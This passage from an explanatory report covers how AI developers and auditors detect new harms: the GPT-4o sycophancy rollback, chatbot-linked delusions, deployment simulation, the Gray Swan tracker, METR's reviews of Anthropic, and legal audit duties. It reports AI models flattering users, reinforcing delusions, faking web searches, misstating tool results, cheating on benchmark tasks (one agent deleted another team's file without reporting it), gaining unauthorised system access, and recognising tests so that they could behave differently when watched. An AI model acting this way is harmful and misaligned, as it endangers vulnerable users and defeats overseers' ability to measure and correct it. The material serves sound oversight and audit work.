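- **Automated tests** of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- **User trials** gave the new version to a small number of people, who seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers**, who spent time talking to the model, were less happy. Some said that it felt slightly off.

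None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models included avoiding it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified sycophancy before the release. They still had no measurement of it to weigh against the results of the user trials, and OpenAI decided to go ahead.

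The user trials were also a less independent check than they seemed. They relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the trials were measuring user approval, which the training had already rewarded.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had recognised the fault within about three days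 of the first release and reversed the update in about five.

OpenAI restored the version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which was true in comparison with the one it replaced.

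### Why a slower change could have escaped notice

The fault in the April update was easy to detect because it appeared suddenly. All of ChatGPT's users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, received the update within two days, so they could compare its replies with those from earlier in the week. The fault was also visible in a single reply, which people could copy and share. Altman had announced the update on social media, so users knew to blame it.

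Suppose instead that OpenAI had reached the same level of flattery in five steps, each making the model 15% more flattering than the version before:

1.15^5 ≈ 2.0

Flattery would have doubled, but if each trial compared a new version only with the one it was replacing, no trial would have shown more than a 15% increase, which might have been mistaken for friendliness. Users would have had time to get used to each increase. Restoring the previous version would have helped little, because it would have been almost as bad.

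The remedy, as with slow rises in case counts, is a fixed baseline. Here, that means keeping an older version running and giving it the same prompts as each new version. This comparison might have raised doubts about the March version before OpenAI restored it.

OpenAI has since described a slow change of this kind, though mostly harmless, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No test score fell. OpenAI was checking GPT-5.1 for verbal habits because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to add the word to the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

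The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a further rise with GPT-5.4 the following March. Analysts compared ChatGPT's optional personalities and found that the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many mentions as other replies. In training, a score meant to encourage nerdiness had also rewarded creature metaphors, and these had spread to replies that did not use that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it overused the same metaphors.

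The goblins were easy to count because the case definition was one word. To count flattery, someone would have to decide when praise becomes excessive, then check that a model could apply the rule. Even for the goblins, finding the cause took about four months from the first count.

### Emotional reliance and delusions

People had warned of these harms years earlier. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers looked into Replika, a companion app that then ran on one of the company's models. Some distressed users said they needed their chatbot companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard predicted that chatbots could induce delusions in people prone to psychosis.

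OpenAI and MIT began studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT in autumn 2024. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although loneliness may also lead people to use it more.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails put this new behaviour on its "radar".

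Rolling Stone reported on chatbot-linked delusions in May. A month later, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan reviewed some of the conversations and concluded that the chatbot was making delusions worse, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) recounts a later New York Times report about a Manhattan accountant whom ChatGPT had reportedly encouraged to stop taking medication and cut off family and friends. By August, people were sharing such stories under the label "AI psychosis" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), which gave families and journalists a term to search for.

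Some relatives looked for a cause themselves. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* describes two husbands who compared their experiences by telephone and realised that both fitted the date of an April update to ChatGPT's memory. This is weak evidence that the memory update was the cause, because OpenAI also released the sycophantic update in April, and people looking back may notice the dates that fit. But OpenAI could have checked this kind of clue against its records within days.

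In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Dazed reports that the company later acknowledged GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short in "recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On 7 August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of the model's safety tests, gave scores for sycophancy but none for emotional dependency, which the company still found hard to measure. After the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

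Parental controls followed in September. OpenAI said an October update came with new test sets for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions or mania. On 27 October the company published its first estimates of how many users were affected and said both subjects would become part of its standard tests. By November it was also searching conversations for suicide and self-harm. By then, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

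Formal medical accounts took even longer to appear. *You're Not Crazy*, a psychiatric case report, describes new psychosis associated with a chatbot. Its writers knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature, about a person who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. According to a December 2025 news account, also titled *You're Not Crazy*, the patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who was trying to contact her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot offered "digital footprints" from his life, and within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital.

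Months after her release, she developed delusions again while using ChatGPT and returned to hospital. When a reaction comes back after a patient resumes a drug, doctors take that as a sign that the drug caused it. The sign is less convincing here, because psychosis often recurs without such a trigger.

| Event | Date | Months after the first emails |
|---|---|---|
| Strange emails reach OpenAI's leaders | March 2025 | 0 |
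| Reports in the national press | May and June 2025 | 2–3 |
| Internal presentation on vulnerable users | June 2025 | 3 |
| Less validating default model | August 2025 | 5 |
| New test sets and first public estimates | October 2025 | 7 |
| News of the psychiatric case report | December 2025 | 9 |

The detection delay was at least three months if OpenAI recognised the harm by June, and at least seven if recognition requires an estimate of the harm's scale. The true delay was probably longer, because people must have been having these conversations for some time before they wrote to Altman. Protecting users took longer still, since OpenAI had to train and release a better model.

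Delusions were harder to notice than the April flattery because they built up in private over many messages. The people affected also often valued the chatbot, so they were unlikely to complain. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, attached users protested and some tried to build their own versions. A company that judged the model by its most vocal users might have concluded that the model should stay.

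OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced further measures, namely tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a planned feature for alerting someone the user has chosen. By then a California court was coordinating lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, is an attempt to find new behaviour before users meet it. It has five steps:

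1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use software to search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write grading instructions for each known or newly found kind, freeze them, and use them to forecast how often the behaviour will occur.
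5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Freezing the instructions matters because a company could otherwise adjust its definitions after seeing the results, and an inaccurate forecast might then look accurate.

GPT-5.2 also rarely identified replayed conversations as tests. When researchers asked it whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests. Replaying conversations therefore reduces the risk that a model will distort the results by behaving better when it identifies a test.

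In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 categories of misbehaviour. When a category's real rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, their simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Thirteen of these changes were in categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

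The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of 11 categories. These larger changes matter most, but a developer can't know in advance which categories will have them.

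Four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

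The simulation predicted the large rise in false statements about tools almost exactly. For each of the other three behaviours, it predicted a fall from the previous model's rate, but the real rate was well above that model's. It predicted that calculator hacking, the fake web searches first seen in GPT-5.1, would almost disappear, but the rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, particularly in the software that generated the replies. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the main problem they suspected.

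The simulation might also miss a tendency to build emotional reliance over many messages, because the new model writes only one reply in a conversation that an older model has shaped. But early experiments with several new replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The simulation also stops before the user answers, so it would miss mistakes like the one with the spreadsheet macro, which became apparent only from the user's response.

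### One discovery is thin evidence

Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But they ran their automated search of the simulation after they already knew what it should find.

Calculator hacking was also easy to find because in GPT-5.1 it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in any of these models. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

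A single success is also weak evidence of how often the method works. A method that finds only one in 20 new behaviours would still have had a 5% chance of finding this one, so a detection rate that low is hard to rule out. To estimate the rate properly, researchers would need many new behaviours, including some that other people had discovered by other means. In this case, the researchers mostly learned what was new from a similar automated search of real conversations, so a fault that both searches overlooked would not count as a miss.

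The goblins show how much the results depend on what the search is for. They became noticeable with the same model as calculator hacking but are not among the study's new behaviours, presumably because the search was for misalignment rather than for anything unusual. Goblins did little harm, but in March 2025 an unusually warm chatbot might not have looked like misalignment either, so the same kind of search could have missed it.

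Better evidence should come from forecasts that OpenAI publishes before a release and checks afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health. OpenAI did not correct these comparisons for the number of categories it tested, so either change could be due to chance. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Improving the method is reasonable, but each change can prevent OpenAI from learning whether the last version worked. Running the old version alongside the new one for one more release would avoid this.

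OpenAI has also extended the method to agents, which edit files, run programs and use online services. Letting an unreleased agent repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the company wants to predict, so another model imitates the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past results. A model shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task identified the real one about half the time, no better than guessing. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

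### From an odd observation to a tracked measure

The GPT-4o, goblin and delusion cases suggest a practical sequence for turning something strange into something that a company can count:

1. **Save the observation.** Keep the conversation or complaint in the person's own words, with the date and the model's version. Altman's strange emails would have been worth keeping together even before anyone knew what they had in common.
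2. **Look for more cases.** For goblins, a word search was enough. For delusions, a model could look for conversations in which a user's claims become steadily more grandiose and the chatbot keeps agreeing.
3. **Write a case definition.** OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that displaces other relationships or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. Borderline examples help here, because a definition that includes every lonely user would be useless.
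4. **Check the labels.** People should read some conversations that the software flagged and some that it did not, and see how often they agree with it.
5. **Count backwards.** Applying the definition to older records can show when the behaviour began. Dividing the count by version, setting or type of user may also reveal the cause, as it did with the Nerdy personality.
6. **Make the measure count.** Freeze it, add it to the tests before each release, and give someone the authority to stop a release because of it. Then repeat the measurement in real use.

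OpenAI published a measure of sycophancy 102 days after the weekend of complaints. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

These figures probably reflect a real improvement, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to satisfy a grader and still have the underlying fault, much as the April version had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. A developer that trains on a measure therefore needs a second measure that it keeps out of training, such as ratings by people who have not seen the grader's instructions.

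While a measure is being built, a company still has to decide whether to release its next model. After the April failure, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on the basis of testers' judgments, even when user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease alone could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models and give feedback before everyone else received them.

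## Audits of systems already in use

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI investigated its own failure and decided how much to publish about it. Outsiders could compare ChatGPT's replies from one week to the next, but they could not see the user trials, the testers' comments or the stored conversations. An audit lets someone other than the company investigate, but the findings depend on what the auditors examine and how much the company shows them.

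### Three things an auditor can examine

An audit of a system's behaviour needs a working model, a set of situations to test it in and a definition of what counts as a case of the harm. To check whether a chatbot encourages delusions, an auditor might play a user with an increasingly grandiose idea in a few hundred conversations, then grade the replies. The result is a rate for one version on certain dates, such as the chatbot endorsing the idea in 12% of conversations. The audit does not show whether the company already knew about the problem.

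An audit of a company's monitoring starts with its detectors, complaint queues and records of past incidents. The auditor can plant cases with a known answer and check how the company handles them. For example, if the auditor holds 60 conversations with the system that fit the company's own definition of a harm and the monitors flag 45, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The auditor can also follow real complaints from arrival to decision and record how long each step took.

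Auditors could also use planted cases to test a company's search for new kinds of harm. Before the company analyses a sample of conversations, an auditor might secretly add several hundred in which the chatbot has an odd but harmless fault, such as gradually copying the user's spelling mistakes. If no analyst mentions the fault, the company would probably also miss a dangerous one that was equally common.

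Audits can also find simple gaps in monitoring. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who sent a harmless message designed to trigger the classifiers through every route into the model would probably have found the gap on the first day.

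A compliance audit starts from a rule, such as a duty to review serious complaints within 48 hours. The auditor samples complaints, checks how quickly each was reviewed, and reports whether the company met the rule and where it fell short. Few suitable rules exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems.

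### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers an ordinary new user | How often real users meet a fault |
| Test accounts | Effects of stated age, memory or a long history; whether safeguards respond | How real users behave |
| Usage records | How often a behaviour occurs, since when and in which version | What happened to people offline |
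| Model internals (the weights, activity inside the network, unedited reasoning) | Signs that the model recognises a test or hides its aims | Effects on users |
| Staff interviews and documents | What the company knew, and which warnings it overruled | Whatever nobody there noticed |

An auditor with several kinds of access may still depend on the company for information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 shortly before its release, it had ten business days to test the model and read its reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An error in the benchmark scores would probably have carried over into METR's conclusions.

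Deeper access also makes a finding harder for others to check. Anyone can repeat a test of a public chatbot and dispute the result, but repeating an analysis of private records requires the same permission the auditor had. The public product may also behave differently from the model that its developer provides to other companies. When ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI first reduced the problem by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, so an auditor who tested the model without those instructions would not have seen the improvement.

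### Testing a live system repeatedly

A single test describes only one version of a product, so an auditor has to repeat the same questions to notice a change. Any difference in the score must then come from the product or from chance. However, the developer may train the model on these questions, perhaps by accident, because they end up among its stored conversations. The auditor can check for this by also asking new questions in the same style. If bad replies fall from 20% to 5% on the fixed questions but only to 18% on the new ones, the model has probably learned the fixed questions.

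The auditor should record the date, account type and version shown on screen for every reply. Companies often release an update to a small share of users first. If it has reached 5% of accounts, an auditor with one account has a 5% chance of seeing it, while one with 20 accounts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20).

To test for harms that build up slowly, an auditor can use a second model to play the user. It might simulate a 14-year-old, or a person who has stopped sleeping, over three simulated weeks without putting anyone at risk. But in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did not predict well how real people fared, so the auditor needs to compare these conversations with real ones donated by volunteers.

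How often to test depends on how long a fault may last. The sycophantic update was in use for about five days. A monthly test would have had about a 17% chance of falling within that period, and a weekly test about 71%. A daily test would have caught it if it measured sycophancy. Asking 200 questions five times each produces 1,000 replies a day, which software can collect and grade cheaply.

An event can also trigger an audit. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

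According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed that the earlier search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

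Having to show records to an outsider exposed a mistake that the company's own investigation had missed. The wider search is more convincing, and it found the four known incidents, which is modest evidence of its sensitivity. But Claude was judging Claude's behaviour, and nobody can read the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside. If an auditor read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing, the rate of missed incidents could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 1,000, or 472,000 in all. Planting disguised copies of known incidents would test the search better than random reading.

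### The Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of repeated outside tests of AI models. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company tests each new release, publishes every result and keeps a dated list of changes. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It also holds public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, and uses their attacks in its tests.

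*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

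OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between Astra and OpenAI's cheaper Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs. If each scenario had three variants, for example, there would be 375 runs per model, and the two would differ by a single run. Results for individual scenarios are even less reliable, since an agent that cheats 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of five runs.

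The tracker would have been useful in April 2025 because one of its benchmarks measures sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did not. Like other prepared tests, it is less suited to finding new harms or estimating how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Testing follows releases, so an unannounced change to a model could go unnoticed until the next release.

Keeping the questions private also means outsiders can't judge whether they are fair. It offers limited protection when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question during the test. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but it also has commercial interests. The tracker's latest changes include results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of one of the company's products.

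### Tests that the model recognises

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from moving cars.

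An AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues used a copy of GPT-5.2 to detect tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

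Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other conversations. If it recognised tests as well as this detector does, it would misbehave in at most 0.11% of test conversations and about 9.5% of real ones. The audit would understate the problem by a factor of at least 86.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows something close to the worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test transcripts, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in the tests are high enough to make it hard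 to trust a result that finds no problem, particularly on deception.

Auditors can remove some of the cues by using ordinary accounts and realistic messages, with typing errors and changes of subject. They can also have the model continue conversations that real people started, as OpenAI does when it simulates a deployment.

### Auditing from public conversations

Most auditors don't have a developer's stored conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers ran their simulation on 100,000 of these conversations for each of three newer models and compared the results with the rates in actual use.

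On average, estimates from WildChat were off by a factof of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private records. If the true rate of a fault was 10 in 100,000 replies, an average error would put the WildChat estimate at about 4 or 24 and the private-records estimate at about 6 or 18. Either estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but an outsider using WildChat could not reliably tell that a harm had doubled.

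WildChat also helped predict which of two models would behave better. These predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for deciding where to look first but too unreliable to justify declaring a product unsafe.

External auditors usually can't see a model's unedited reasoning either. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the software that graded misaligned behaviour, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. All these figures come from OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may be a worse guide to other companies' products, and it contains little that resembles the work of today's agents. A newer public collection, with donated conversations from several chatbots, would help external auditors more than a larger sample from WildChat.

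### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An auditor can also examine a company's argument that its own system is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's models as they stood in mid-July. On misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, after calling it very low in February.

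Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not plant cases in the monitoring system or read a sample of its alerts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

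Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The argument from limited ability weakens as models become more capable, so the finding for July offers little reassurance about later models.

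The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not reveal the examples in its review, but it could tell readers what it had concluded from them.

METR had found similar problems in its review of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. An important part of that evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report after the review.

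METR had much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the same access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

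Readers can check less of this work than of the lighter October review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have assumed that the remaining evidence was all METR had used.

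All of these reviews concern catastrophic risks from the models themselves. None was meant to establish whether Anthropic would notice a new psychological harm among its users. To assess that, auditors would need similar access to a different part of the company, including its complaint queues, its periodic searches of conversations and the people who decide which unusual findings to investigate.

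### What legal duties to audit have achieved

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75.

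The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The calculation also leaves out age and disability. A tool that rejected nearly every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios, and its auditor would have complied with the law.

Few employers published audit reports or notices. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and an employer whose audit reveals a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool does not. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the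 law, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that the agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, and when the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The agency had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

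The European Union's Digital Services Act has produced far more audits, because companies have less room to opt out. The European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering its duties to remove illegal content, explain how it recommends content, and assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to mental health. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The company has a month to adopt any recommendations from the auditor or explain why not. It must later publish the audit, but may remove confidential parts.

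The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. They made many specific criticisms that companies had to answer in public, which New York's law does not require. But the act does not define terms such as "timely" and "diligent", so auditors often measured companies against benchmarks the companies had chosen. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been especially valuable.

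Annual audits are also slow. The first companies came under these duties in August 2023, so a failure that began the following month might not have appeared in a public audit for 14 months. The duty to assess risks is still a useful model for novel harms, because the company has to look for harms that the law does not list in detail. An auditor adds little by only confirming that the company wrote an assessment, but could show whether the company's search works by comparing last year's assessment with the harms that have since come to light.

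### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss them

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

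Anthropic began the arrangement with METR a month later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it for money. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

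SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff for the task and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that govern financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

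METR's record is a partial answer. It takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, apart from free use of the models, and it has repeatedly published criticism that the company must have disliked. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, and METR knows this when it writes one. Other companies also don't have to follow Anthropic's example, although Google, Meta and OpenAI joined it in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

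Supporters of mandatory audits reply that a law could fix these weaknesses. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues argued for a public board to accredit and oversee AI auditors. The best evidence that such rules matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment they ran there with the state regulator. For randomly chosen factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

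A regulator could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a levy, assigning auditors and having a second team repeat part of each audit. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat because a model, unlike a factory's chimney, may have changed by the next week, so the developer would have to keep the audited version available. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for developers or would like to. A strict ban on such ties might leave independent auditors who can't recognise a misleading test.

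Opponents also worry that a legal duty will turn audits into checklists, and New York's experience supports that concern. But fixed items make results comparable across companies and years, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. A law could require a short list of fixed measurements and reserve part of the auditor's time for investigating anything unusual. The investigation would have no pass mark, so the company could not prepare for it as it could for the fixed measurements.

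Audits need separate rules for publishing their findings. Full disclosure could reveal trade secrets, private conversations or ways around a safeguard, and a company that expects every remark to become public may tell its auditor less. METR's terms are a workable minimum for the public version because they let readers see where evidence is missing. The complete findings could go to a regulator, which would then learn what the company knew and when.

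## Duties to report, and the decision to withdraw a system

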